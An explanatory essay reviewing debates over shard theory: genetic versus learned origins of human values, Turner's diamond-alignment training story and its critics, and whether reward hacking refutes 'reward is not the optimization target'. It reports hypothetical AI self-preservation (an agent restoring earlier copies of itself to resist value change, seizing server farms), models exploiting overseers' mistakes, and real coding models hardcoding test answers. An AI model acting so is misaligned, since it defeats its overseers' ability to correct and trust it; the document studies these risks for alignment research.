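3. To react to a thought, an inborn circuit needs a connection to whatever carries that thought.
4. Genes therefore cannot build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.
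5. So genes must influence most values and biases indirectly, through fairly simple machinery such as reward circuits and the settings of the learning process.

Nerve cells in the eye sit in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that sets off a reward. But Turner thinks genes cannot build a similar detector for when someone is thinking about their family, considering cheating on a partner, or noticing a sunk cost.

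The weakest part of the argument is the claim that genes can't specify a connection to a concept because its location in the brain varies between people. Perhaps everyone's concept of a person forms in the same place relative to simpler concepts, such as edges and shapes, and genes could specify that relative position. Turner rejected this because people blind from birth have very different brain layouts. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others too. One commenter replied that nobody knows how the brain's layout relates to its computations, so the difference might not matter.

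Another commenter thought genes could identify a concept by examples instead of by its location in the brain. They might encode a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect to whichever cells responded to them most strongly. They could identify death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Pope doubted that this would work for abstract concepts, which vary too much between cultures. He added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad, and that people would fear it even without such a mechanism because it prevents them from getting anything else they value. Turner agreed that the mechanism was possible in theory, but thought it unlikely to explain much of human thought.

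Turner first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, he gave about 8 per cent to the claim that genes can access several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had considered pecking innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements inside the egg. This supports Turner only weakly, because it shows that a supposedly innate behaviour has a developmental history, but not that reward played any part in it.

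Jacob Cannell, who had argued in 2015 that the brain is a general learning machine, suggested how evolution might have solved the problem. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby, which is usually a parent. In his account, a simple inborn detector guides the chick until a learned, detailed representation of that particular parent takes over. This also explains why a chick can mistakenly attach itself to a human or a glider during the early period. Cannell thought similar detectors could explain sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy.

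Turner replied that imprinting relies on direct sensory cues, so it does not show that genes can find a learned concept. He also could not think of a proxy that would reliably detect "someone is cheating me". Pope agreed that genes can use the senses to guide what an animal learns. They disagreed about how many values genes can shape this way, a difference that the word "inaccessible" overstates. Ngo complained that people might disagree about whether an influence counts as indirect or as direct specification. Turner had considered writing that values "seem" inaccessible, but kept the stronger title.

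### Miller's evidence from genetics

In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory had revived the blank-slate view of the mind. He knew that Pope and Turner allowed for some inborn rewards, but pointed out that every credible blank-slate theory does. He objected that they left too little else to genes.

His main evidence was about heritability, which measures how much of the difference between people in a population is due to genetic differences:

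heritability = variance in the trait due to genetic differences ÷ total variance in the trait

Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so researchers attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes. Suppose scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4. The environment that twins share, such as their parents and home, accounts for another 0.1 of the variation in scores, and the remaining 0.5 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences and measurement errors.

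Miller gave these figures, among others:

| Trait | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Average across 17,804 human traits | 0.49 |
| Political values | about 0.40 |
| The "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion | about 0.40 |
| Obesity | about 0.45 |
| General intelligence in infancy | about 0.20 |
| General intelligence in adulthood | about 0.80 |
| Average across 476 estimates for animal behaviour | 0.24 |

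The first average comes from a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers and over 14 million pairs of twins. Miller also cited evidence of genetic influence on food preferences, moral intuitions, vegetarianism, religiosity and voter turnout.

Miller argued that these findings contradict the assumption that most of the brain's circuits start out random and learn from scratch. He added that if genes mostly set up a few rewards before birth, heritability should fall as experience accumulates, but it often rises. Brain-imaging studies also find genetic influence on the structure of the whole cortex, not only on the older regions that contain the reward circuits. He was moderately confident in this argument and thought a revised shard theory might survive it.

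One of his arguments was that genes can encode a brain's design without scanning a finished brain, just as they do for a heart. This did not address Turner's claim, which was about how a brain develops and did not deny that evolution can favour people who avoid death. Another commenter explained the difference using the blink reflex, for which genes seem to contain a recipe that works in any baby. No baby wants dollar bills, so the recipe for that desire must include a great deal of experience. The question is whether an abstract fear of death also requires experience.

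### Heritable does not mean hardwired

Pope was surprised that Miller read the theory as a blank-slate view, and said he and Turner should have been clearer. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, which matches the average Miller cited. He said the theory was about how genes influence values and predicted no specific level of heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism.

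Turner had already answered a similar objection under the September essay. He expected mathematical ability to be heritable, although our distant ancestors had little use for mathematics and evolution probably never built a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how well people learn with the brain regions they use for mathematics. He expected similar explanations for the heritability of biases. Genes could also make one person's reward circuits respond more strongly than another's, and he saw no reason these circuits couldn't differ by sex or change with age.

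This distinction is correct. Playing basketball seems to be heritable, perhaps mainly because height is. Researchers have also found heritable differences in attitudes to pyjama parties, though nobody supposes that genes contain a circuit for those. Conversely, genes build a hand with five fingers, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most differences come from accidents. Heritability concerns differences between people, whereas Turner's argument is mostly about things nearly everyone shares, such as caring about one's family.

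High heritability doesn't mean that experience is unimportant. Why Evolution Is True's *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes* (2021) notes that a heritability of 80 per cent for height doesn't mean that four feet of a five-foot person come from genes. The average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War, even though height is strongly heritable.

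The psychologist Eric Turkheimer proposed in 2000 that all human behavioural traits are heritable. *Book Review*, an essay on his later book about nature and nurture, stresses that observational data alone cannot explain why people behave as they do. If Turkheimer's generalization is right, both Miller and Pope should expect values to be heritable, so evidence of heritability cannot show which of them is right.

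Turner and Steven Byrnes also thought Miller had misread the assumption about the cortex, which is that it starts out random *locally*. Byrnes compared the cortex to an image-recognition network. The designer chooses which layers connect and makes the network process neighbouring pixels together, but the individual connections start out random and the network has to learn everything it knows. Similarly, genes can lay out the cortex's large-scale wiring without specifying what it will learn.

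The amount of detail that genes can specify is also limited. Cannell estimated that the connections in an adult brain can store about 10¹⁵ bits, about a million times more than the genome holds. But a short program can produce a long output, and Miller never claimed that genes list every connection. The estimate makes local randomness in the brain's wiring plausible, but it doesn't rule out an inborn circuit for a particular value.

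Turner did not think the assumption was essential to his account of how reward forms shards. If it were false, though, he would put less weight on that account and look for other ways evolution had influenced values. Evidence of detailed inborn wiring in the cortex would therefore matter more to him than any heritability figure.

### Byrnes between the two sides

Byrnes shared Turner's premise about learned concepts, but he found twin studies compelling and thought the inborn part of the mind has a larger role than Pope and Turner's word "crude" suggests. He guessed that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. For example, genes may affect which qualities a person finds pleasant in neighbours, but nobody has a gene for liking a particular neighbour. Byrnes would call such likings desires,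 and thought Pope and Turner caused confusion by calling them "values".

Byrnes's account of disgust as partly inborn and partly learned fits the same pattern. He also thinks the brain's built-in rewards change with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty. Asterisk describes these rewards as controlling both what the rest of the brain learns and when it learns it. This answers Miller's point that some heritable values, such as mate preferences, appear long after birth.

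Byrnes also proposed that heritability rises with age because adults have had more time than children to find the lives they like. He gave the example of a girl, Alice, whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, although he did not know what kind of reward could do that. If she never meets such ideas as a child, she won't be an authoritarian child. As an adult she will have met many more people and arguments, and may have found the ones that suit her. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes extended this work into a long introduction to twin and adoption studies and their limits.

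His explanation reconciles Miller's data with learning from reward, but it weakens part of shard theory. If people with similar inborn rewards tend to end up with similar values despite different childhoods, final values depend less on the path of training than they would under Chan's sixth thesis. Miller also reported that growing up in the same household usually makes little difference to adult traits. This is hard to explain if values come from a history of rewards, because parents supply many of a child's early rewards.

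Pope and Turner could reply that siblings in the same house have quite different experiences, and that identical twins still differ considerably. One commenter added that most twin studies cover a single culture, so they provide little evidence about how far values differ between cultures. These replies allow for path dependence, but they do not explain why the experiences siblings share matter so little.

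### Evidence about particular fears and biases

Miller thought it was a mistake to start by asking what genes can hardwire. Evolutionary psychologists instead start from the problem a behaviour solves, and this has worked well across thousands of species. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which he regarded as a fear of death built into the body. Turner agreed that evolution had produced many such adaptations, but thought they did not show that it could act on abstract concepts. He imagined frogs that know a certain current is dangerous but cannot detect it with any one sense. If evolution had failed to make them avoid it, biologists would see the frogs' many successful adaptations and might never notice the missing one.

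Fear of snakes and spiders was once a favourite example of an inborn fear. Psychologists proposed that people learn to fear these animals faster than harmless things and lose the fear more slowly. A research review quoted in *Heritability* found that faster learning had rarely been observed. Most of the evidence for slower loss came from one laboratory, and a large majority of all the studies found no difference. This weakens a standard example against Pope and Turner. But an inborn fear of snakes would not have refuted them, because snakes have a distinctive shape and genes can link fear to things the senses detect.

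People also differ in ways that look too basic to be learned. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a comparison of 16 societies published in 1966, American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suggested that growing up among buildings with square corners produces the illusion. This is a good reason not to assume that a widespread bias is hardwired, but the evidence concerns vision, and reward may have played no part.

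Kulveit's argument that bodily signals connect old circuits to new concepts remains harder to answer. A later review of Turner's essay made the same argument, noting that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the body's fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits more, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts through them. The thought does trigger the response, but the link between them could equally be learned.

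### What the 2024 review found

In his summary of shard theory, Chan had asked experts in psychology and neuroscience to judge its account of people. Rishika Bose, a recent cognitive science graduate, took this up in June 2024 with *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?*, a four-week course project. Bose thought the theory described conditioning fairly well, since conditioning depends on context and the brain's reward system connects to regions involved in motivation, emotion and planning.

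But conditioning is only one kind of learning, and Bose thought the theory left out top-down processes such as deliberate attention. Bright or loud things capture attention from the bottom up, as do things that have led to reward before. In a 2016 experiment, people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. They became quicker at finding the rewarded colours, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. A different brain network directs attention from the top down, according to a person's current goal, as when someone decides to concentrate on a lecture.

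Bose found a similar division in how people act. Someone may reach for a colleague's juice out of habit, then stop on realizing whose it is. People also learn most of the ideas behind their long-term plans from others, by imitation or instruction, rather than from their own rewards. However, people do not always act on their conscious goals. For example, wanting to be healthy does not reliably keep someone out of the sweet shop.

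A commenter with a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience agreed with the review. The commenter thought shard theory was right about networks trained by RL but wrong in important ways about people, who choose explicit goals through a separate process. They also thought shards could not hide predictions from one another, because complex predictions pass through consciousness.

The claim that shard theory has no room for top-down influence goes too far. The child in the juice story has a world model and makes plans, and Udell's student turns down a law school for deliberate reasons. But because the theory doesn't specify a planner, Pope and Turner cannot say when a conscious plan will override a habit. The objection that people can change their values after being told something is more serious. A person can read about factory farming and give up meat the next day. Pope and Turner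 would have to trace this to earlier rewards for sympathy or consistency, and it is hard to think of a conversion they could not explain this way.

Bose also thought brain structure mattered more than the theory allows, since a dog with a human's experiences would still have different values from a human. A reader named Martin replied that a dog could not have a human's experiences. He later suggested that the claim that values don't depend on brain design holds only when comparing learners with the same rewards and abilities. This makes the claim much weaker than it sounded, because rewards and abilities are two of the main ways in which brains differ.

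### Observations that would separate the theories

Martin's version of shard theory predicts that children who are deaf because of a defect in the ear will have similar values to children who are deaf because of a defect in the brain, provided the two groups have otherwise similar abilities and experiences. A consistent difference would suggest that brain structure influences values in some way other than through abilities and experiences. In practice, it would be hard to find brain defects that affect only hearing.

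A commenter on Turner's essay proposed looking for a gene whose only effect detectable without a brain scan is to change how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would suggest that evolution can adjust a single abstract concept, whatever the mechanism. Miller himself reported that most traits depend on many genes with tiny effects, and that each gene affects many traits. This pattern would be expected if genes act through general learning settings, but height shows it too, so it is only slight evidence against such targeted adjustment.

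Twin studies could test the theory better if researchers also measured rewards. They might record how strongly young children respond to sweetness, smiles and new toys, then track what the children are rewarded for as they grow up. If Pope and Turner are right, genes should predict adult values only through these responses, the children's abilities and ways of learning, and the experiences that follow. If genes still influenced family loyalty, say, after accounting for all of these, that would be evidence for Miller's view.

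Researchers could test Bose's objection by comparing children who are only told that some unfamiliar practice is wrong with children who also win approval for objecting to it. Shard theory implies that the approval should matter a great deal, especially months later and when no adult is present. If the children who were only told held the value just as firmly, reward would matter less than Pope and Turner claim. The review quoted in *Heritability* also found that simple instructions can change a conditioned fear, which suggests that telling people things can be powerful.

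## Could shard theory tell developers how to give an AI chosen values?

Pope and Turner hoped that developers could use rewards to build chosen shards in a machine, but the developers would also have to keep those shards in control of its behaviour as it became more capable. Udell's *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* (2022) sketched a version of this plan. Researchers would first learn how trained systems form values, then use that knowledge to instil one target value, such as niceness, in a powerful language model. They would leave the rest of the alignment problem to people working with that model. Udell acknowledged that this was "easier said than done". Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022) went into far more detail.

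### A training story about diamonds

Turner's aim was an AI that cares about real diamonds. Diamonds are much easier to describe than human values, but the task still tests whether developers can choose what a system wants. The AI could easily come to value something that merely accompanied diamonds in training. In the story the AI kills everyone, and Turner still counts this as a success as long as it goes on to make many diamonds.

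Training starts without any reward. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, then to imitate people moving around in a simulation, before the developers put it in control of a real robot. The data includes more diamonds than usual, and recordings of people walking to diamonds because they want them. Turner expects this to give the network a concept of diamonds much like ours and some ability to get around.

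The developers then reward the robot for going near diamonds, using a policy gradient method. The network can already recognize a diamond and walk up to things, so Turner expects the easiest change to be linking the two, so that the robot approaches a diamond when one is nearby. Approaching anything shiny would earn the same reward, so the developers also put the robot in front of a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that is not a diamond, and penalize it for approaching. Any rule that ignores whether the object is a diamond should now do worse. Turner thinks nobody needs to define how pure a diamond has to be, because the robot will steer most strongly towards whatever it most clearly recognizes as a diamond.

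The developers then give the robot harder tasks, such as chess and mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. Each task strengthens some skills specific to it, but the diamond-shard should grow the most because diamonds are present every time. The developers also offer gambles, penalizing the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarding it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. Turner expects the robot to also pick up shards for playing games and gaining power, and weaker ones for human approval and for reward itself.

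Because the network never stops learning to predict, it eventually has to predict its own behaviour. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is in sight. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly expect to leave the house without eating any. An agent that can predict its own behaviour can also foresee that some further training would make it care less about diamonds. It avoids such training because the change would lead to fewer diamonds, perhaps by restoring an earlier copy of itself whenever its values shift. Turner thinks it would be better placed than human engineers to preserve its values, because it can read its own parameters and try out changes on a copy.

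Finally, the agent resolves the conflicts between its shards. One shard might make the agent stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss its only chance to acquire a hundred others. If the agent collected the hundred first, it would end up with more diamonds and could still look at the nearby one afterwards, so it rewrites itself to act that way. Turner calls this a "values handshake". It leaves the agent with a fixed utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

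Turner saw no fundamental obstacle to a plan of this kind and thought its open problems looked like ordinary research, though he warned that he had made up many details and that many would turn out wrong. He thought language models were a more likely route to very capable AI than RL, but was more comfortable thinking about RL. He was not trying to build a machine that cares only about maximizing diamonds, which he considered "extremely hard and anti-natural". He thought researchers could check on weak models whether the right concept and the right shard form. He was less sure how to make the shard survive once the agent can think about its own values, and wanted a better theory of this. He expected human values to be harder to instill, partly because an AI would need a range of them.

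### Soares's objections

A week later, Soares replied in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). His first objection was that the training was unlikely to produce anything very intelligent. He argued that a robot that only learns to approach diamonds has no need to think, and that if developers put it in situations that require thinking, the rewards will build goals that have more to do with understanding the world or using memory efficiently than with diamonds. Turner answered that his tasks do require thinking, and that developers can take any task with a lot of room for skill and put a diamond at the end. He agreed that other shards would grow too. Other readers thought the robot might never get far beyond imitating people, because policy gradient methods need so many trials. Turner conceded that the plan was inefficient and said he had not tried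 to make it efficient.

Soares also expected any diamond goal to come with many near misses, such as a taste for glittering things or for being close to diamonds. John Wentworth, Team Shard's official mentor, raised a similar point in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that because the robot in the story is never rewarded for making diamonds, it might only want to be near them, and might even dislike the existence of diamonds far away. He suggested rewarding it directly for the amount of diamond in the world. Turner agreed that developers could do this, but expected a shard for acquiring diamonds to extend to making them. He pointed out that he would like to see people surround a star with solar collectors, though nobody had ever rewarded him for it. He asked Soares why the robot would learn the near misses instead of the diamond goal rather than alongside it. He accepted that the diamond-shard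 might not form properly, and called this a primary way he expected the plan to fail.

Soares's most serious objection was that he saw no reason to expect an AI reflecting on its values to settle on diamonds. For example, many people who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care more about people they cannot see, or that they need not care as much about people they can. The strength of a value before reflection does not reliably predict the outcome either. A person may love mocking their opponents, feel only slight unease about it, and still side with the unease on reflection.

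Turner replied that an agent guided mainly by diamonds would reject any new values that it expected to produce fewer diamonds. He thought the value in the mocking example loses because it directly conflicts with other powerful values such as kindness, whereas shards for diamonds and staples compete only for materials and energy, which they could divide. He still called Soares's worry legitimate.

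His reply assumes that the diamond-shard controls the agent's thinking at that moment. One reader thought a shard for doing science or gaining power would have much more influence, because it would be tied to the planning the agent uses to reflect. The other shards might end up like the urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, which people plan around and do not regard as a moral principle. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Larsen questioned whether values protect themselves at all, citing philosophically inclined teenagers who go through a nihilist phase. He added that the phase quickly ends, so the example suggests that values can lapse and then recover.

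Another reader proposed a remedy in the spirit of the theory. Reflection is one more context, so developers could put the system in situations that make it reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But this would also reward an agent that stated the conclusion without believing it, so developers would need a way to tell the difference.

Soares's last point was that Turner had taken on a different problem. Soares's institute had posed the diamond problem to test whether anybody knew how to aim a mind at a chosen target, even with unlimited computing power. An AI that makes some diamonds while doing many other things would teach researchers little about that. Turner answered that he had never claimed to solve the original problem and thought it was badly chosen. He compared his proposal to advising someone to use deep learning to recognize images, which is good advice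 even though nobody who gives it knows how the trained network will work inside. However, developers can test an image recognizer on new pictures and throw it away if it fails, while in Turner's story the decisive test comes when the agent is already too capable for anyone to correct.

### What if the developers make mistakes?

Wentworth thought most pieces of the story were right, but he considered it a fatal flaw that Turner had originally written as if the developers would reward the robot perfectly. People make systematic mistakes. If a good fake sometimes fools the developers, "approach whatever looks like a diamond to a person" will match their rewards better than "approach diamonds". Training will then strengthen the lookalike shard more, and it will outweigh the diamond shard when the two later conflict.

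Pope replied that learners rarely work out where their rewards come from. He said that people have to read about their own reward circuits, and that even neuroscientists don't usually try to maximize the activity of theirs. Wentworth answered that the robot would not have to understand the whole process, only some simple regularity in the mistakes. He recalled an AI that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, but instead learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it seemed to be grasping it.

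Pope then suggested that the robot would end up with many shards, each with a slightly different idea of a diamond, and might, for example, prefer polished gems to large rough slabs. Wentworth did not see how this would help, since shards that shared a mistake could outvote the rest.

Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how errors add up. Suppose the developers judge 1,000 approaches and get 10 wrong, each time because a good fake fooled them. The lookalike shard fits all 1,000 judgements and the diamond-shard fits 990. Turner leaned towards something like a shard's strength growing in proportion to the number of judgements it fits, which would make the lookalike shard about 1 per cent stronger. Wentworth expected strength to grow exponentially. If each extra match doubled it, the lookalike shard would end up 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as strong. He later said his argument did not depend on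 exponential growth, because other things, such as very long and varied training, could also favour the lookalike.

Turner's defence depended on timing. He imagined developers judging between 50 and 1,000 approaches at the very start of RL, when the network already has a concept of diamonds but has not yet encountered the developers' judgements. Many later rewards would come from things like collecting diamonds in video games, which he thought would do little to strengthen a lookalike shard. He accepted that he should not have written "perfectly", and said the exchange had left him a little more worried.

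Another participant said either side could be right, depending on what the robot learns first. If it learns how the developers make mistakes before it has settled on valuing diamonds, it will exploit the mistakes and its values will drift. If it has settled on valuing diamonds first, it will foresee that exploiting the mistakes would change its values, and so it won't exploit them. Wentworth expected the robot to learn about the mistakes first, because controlling one's own training is a very advanced skill.

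Turner's plan therefore needs training to be strongly path dependent, and one commenter doubted that it would be in very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, so early training may have less lasting effect, although developers also train larger networks on more data, which could restore the effect. The commenter thought it "too good to be true" that path dependence would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner pointed out that this was no reason for it not to work, though it is also no reason to expect that it will.

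Correct rewards may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) reported that a language model took a shortcut more often after training on answers that didn't use it. By their count, half of the written reasoning behind those answers mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests. Developers would therefore have to check the reasoning as well as the outcome.

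### Kwa's nineteen conditions

Shortly before Turner published his story, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa spent an hour with Udell listing what could go wrong with a plan of this kind. In the plan Kwa described in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022), developers would first measure how rewards shape behaviour in existing RL systems. They would use the results to build shards for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let people modify the system, into a powerful model. Then they would scale the model up to superhuman ability while its values settled. Kwa and Udell came up with nineteen conditions for the plan to work.

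The relation between rewards and behaviour would have to be simple enough for developers to work backwards from the behaviour they want, and it would have to hold for stronger systems too. Kwa worried most about the second condition. A corrigibility shard might respond to situations that no longer occur once the system is superhuman, or it might stay simple while competing shards get smarter and take over. Conversely, shards against working around humans might become so strong that they reject nearly every plan, making the system useless.

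Kwa thought the comparison with people failed at this step, because human values do not seem to settle through bargaining alone. His own concern for animal suffering, for example, is hard to describe as one shard beating another. It came partly from his culture, partly from reasoning that animal suffering resembled human suffering, and partly from going vegan for a month and deciding that this version of himself had better moral intuitions.

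Kwa concluded that shard theory replaces the problems of outer and inner alignment with new ones that are not clearly easier. Turner disagreed because he thought the older approach of dividing alignment into outer and inner problems goes against the way learning systems tend to develop. He also worried that talk about corrigibility would lead people back to positions they had already taken in old debates. Kwa granted that this was reasonable from Turner's point of view, and limited his claim to the case where the older division is as sound as Evan Hubinger believed.

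### Choices nobody knows how to make

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner applied similar doubts to human values in *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023). By "magic" he meant steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. After Turner objected to the word, Steiner changed the title to one about "free parameters".

One such step is choosing how hard the tasks should be. If they are too simple, the agent can succeed with rules that have nothing to do with people. If they are too hard, it may learn poor substitutes for what the developers intended. Steiner compared tasks that are too hard to teaching a beginner chess by having them play only against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, with a reward for every captured piece. The beginner would learn to capture pieces but still lose the game. Developers would also have to decide whether to reward kindness to individuals or to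 groups, over what period, and what the agent should do in moral dilemmas. They would have to get the timing of reflection right too, because an agent that starts protecting its values too early will lock in crude ones, and one that starts too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in its rewards.

Turner replied that he had raised many of these questions himself. He also thought it quite plausible that the plan needed little more work, because value formation might be that robust. Steiner asked how anyone would find out whether it was. Turner answered that it could be true without anyone being justified in their confidence about it. Steiner replied that a process is robust only to some range of choices, and that developers who understand the problem poorly are likely to choose something outside that range.

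A more sympathetic commenter thought developers had plenty of room for error, since nearly any human-friendly values would prevent extinction and developers could improve the rest over time. The commenter also thought shards against locking in one's values would be easy to create, and mentioned that their own values still changed. Steiner replied that people lock in their values when they avoid heroin, and that RL agents will not necessarily do this in a good way just because people do.

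Turner is right to distinguish what is true from what anyone knows, but the distinction does not help a developer who has to choose the training settings. The maze team's wrong forecasts show that this is hard even in a toy case. Steiner proposed using simple environments such as Atari games to study how different training schedules affect behaviour in new situations. Turner had suggested much the same in July 2022.

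### From reflexes to agents

Turner's story also has to explain how simple rules become goal-directed agents, a gap that Ngo and another critic pointed out. In a footnote to the diamond essay, Turner offered a partial account. He supposed that the network learns to draft a plan, predict its consequences and revise it. Once the diamond-shard can influence the revisions, it pushes every plan towards more diamonds, so the agent can decide to take over server farms even though no reward strengthened that act. This explains how a shard could come to act flexibly, but most of the flexibility comes from the planner. The shard supplies only a standard for judging plans, which is very close to what people ordinarily call a goal. Turner also said he was confused about how shards are like agents, and in 2024 he wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past introductory material.

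The missing part matters for alignment because one of the theory's claims, according to Chan, is that shards which plan ahead will end up in control. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, asked Turner whether agents controlled by such shards would eventually maximize a utility function. Turner expected many of them to, but thought this was a fairly mild claim. He gave the example of caring about both dogs and diamonds, and daydreaming about dogs when he should be working. Both shards would benefit from a rule against this. He saw a utility function as a rule of this kind that the agent makes for itself, and thought the shards would reject one they expected to fill the universe with crude imitations of dogs and diamonds. Dai replied that the shards might choose badly, that a function that suited the AI's shards might not suit people, and that competition might force AI systems to become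 maximizers before they were ready.

Soares and Turner agree more about the starting point than their exchange suggests. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, Soares wrote that he expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" that sorts itself out in unpredictable ways. Both expect a jumble of partial goals to become more orderly, but they disagree about whether developers can know beforehand which goals will survive.

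Some later commenters thought developers could influence an AI's values without a theory of shards. One argued, after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, that AI systems learn human values more easily than they learn most abilities, and that the data matters much more than the learning algorithm, so whoever controls the data more or less controls the values. Another replied that a good outcome does not require an AI to share all human values. The 2025 shortcut experiment poses a problem for a simple version of the first commenter's view, because clean answers still led to worse behaviour.

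The discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opened with the hope that language models' written reasoning would now make such questions easier to settle. One participant answered that shard theory describes current models fairly well, since they do not maximize one goal or aim at reward. But the participant thought it described animals better than adult humans, and called it "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to more capable systems. The participant expected greater intelligence and reflection to turn those systems into maximizers by default, possibly of reward, and thought developers might try to delay this.

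If that is right, shard theory could still be useful before the change, when developers can most easily alter a system. But to choose the system's final values, they would need to predict which shards will win. Turner and Chan said only that they expected, in general terms, that the winners would be shards that plan ahead and are active in most situations. That would describe a shard for gaining power at least as well as one for diamonds.

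## Does reward hacking refute "reward is not the optimization target"?

In 2025, people who used language models for programming often caught them cheating. When asked to write a function that passed certain tests, a model would sometimes write code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Most people called this reward hacking, and some asked Turner whether it refuted his July 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

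The answer depends on what he had claimed. Turner later sorted the essay into three claims:

1. Reward is not a trained system's goal by definition. Anyone who thinks a system pursues reward has to give a reason.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Systems trained by RL will not mainly pursue the reward signal itself.

The first claim is a point of logic. A standard textbook defines RL as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This describes the purpose of the training, which is easy to confuse with what the trained system wants. One commenter on the essay insisted that reward must "by definition" be what RL agents optimize. Turner also recalled challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk that Turner understood as teaching that RL trains reward maximizers.

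The second claim is that reward only sets how strongly training adjusts the network, and does not rank outcomes as a utility function does. For example, a developer who gives a robot one point for each piece of rubbish in the bin has not told it how much a clean floor is worth. Turner suggested calling reward a "cognition-updater" to make this clearer.

Only the third claim is a prediction. Turner called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". His example was receiving the reward for pizza without eating any. He added that an agent could fit this description without containing any representation of reward.

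Turner argued that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that want reward, contrary to what many people had reasoned. He gave the same counterexample from evolution as Hubinger and colleagues. He also pointed out that training selects for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

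### An action the learner hardly ever tries

Turner's prediction also depends on which actions a learner tries. Some RL algorithms have been proved to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every action. A person whose brain learned this way would eventually travel across the world to take an enormously rewarding drug. Turner thought the theorems were irrelevant to real systems because an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

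The argument becomes precise if the left-and-right learner from the first section has a third action, tampering with the counter that records reward. Tampering earns 20, while going left still earns 1 and going right earns nothing. The scores for left and right start at 0 and the score for tampering starts at −7, so the learner's initial probability of tampering is about 1 in 2,200.

The learner goes left and receives its reward of 1. The scores for left and right move to about 0.25 and −0.25, as before, and the probability of tampering falls very slightly. The reward of 20 for tampering has no effect because the learner has not tried tampering. After a thousand rewarded moves to the left, the probability of tampering is about 1 in 35,000, and the chance that the learner has tampered at least once is about 5 per cent.

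If the learner tampers at that point, the update raises the score for tampering by about 10 and lowers the score for going left by about the same amount. On its next turn, the learner tampers with a probability above 99 per cent, despite a thousand earlier reinforced moves. It now fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, although it has no representation of reward. The habit of going left made the first accidental tampering less likely, but the chance of at least one such accident over a million moves is above 70 per cent.

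The example leaves out foresight, which is what would lead the child with a juice-shard to refuse the wireheading button. Turner thought that an agent used to getting a reward of 1 for raspberries would likewise avoid a maze containing a blueberry worth 100, because it would foresee that the blueberry would change what it pursued.

A commenter called the abilities of the agent in Turner's example a bizarre combination, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change it should also be able to predict the reward. The commenter was sure that EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model, would go for the blueberry. Turner replied that people noticed that vices are habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuits. The two disagreed about how the agent judges its plans. An agent that scores them by predicted reward enters the maze, while one that scores them by the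 raspberries it expects stays out. Turner's example assumes the second kind.

### Was anyone making this mistake?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI systems on human feedback, agreed that trained policies probably do not purely optimize anything. But he thought a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually do better by choosing actions it expected to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time.

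His reason was that rewards diverge from task completion in ordinary training unless developers take extraordinary care. In Wentworth's example, whenever a fake diamond fools the developers, a robot that aims to please them scores higher than one that aims at diamonds, without first having to stumble on a reward button. This objection is stronger than the blueberry example because it does not require the rare action on which Turner's argument depended.

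Turner replied that a higher score explains why training ought to produce such a robot, but not how it would. A network learning to solve mazes has to represent walls and exits because its moves depend on them, but it has no similar need to represent where a computer stores its reward. Christiano argued that the same reasoning would make it surprising that GPT-3, an early language model, learned to use the meanings of words instead of mere statistical associations.

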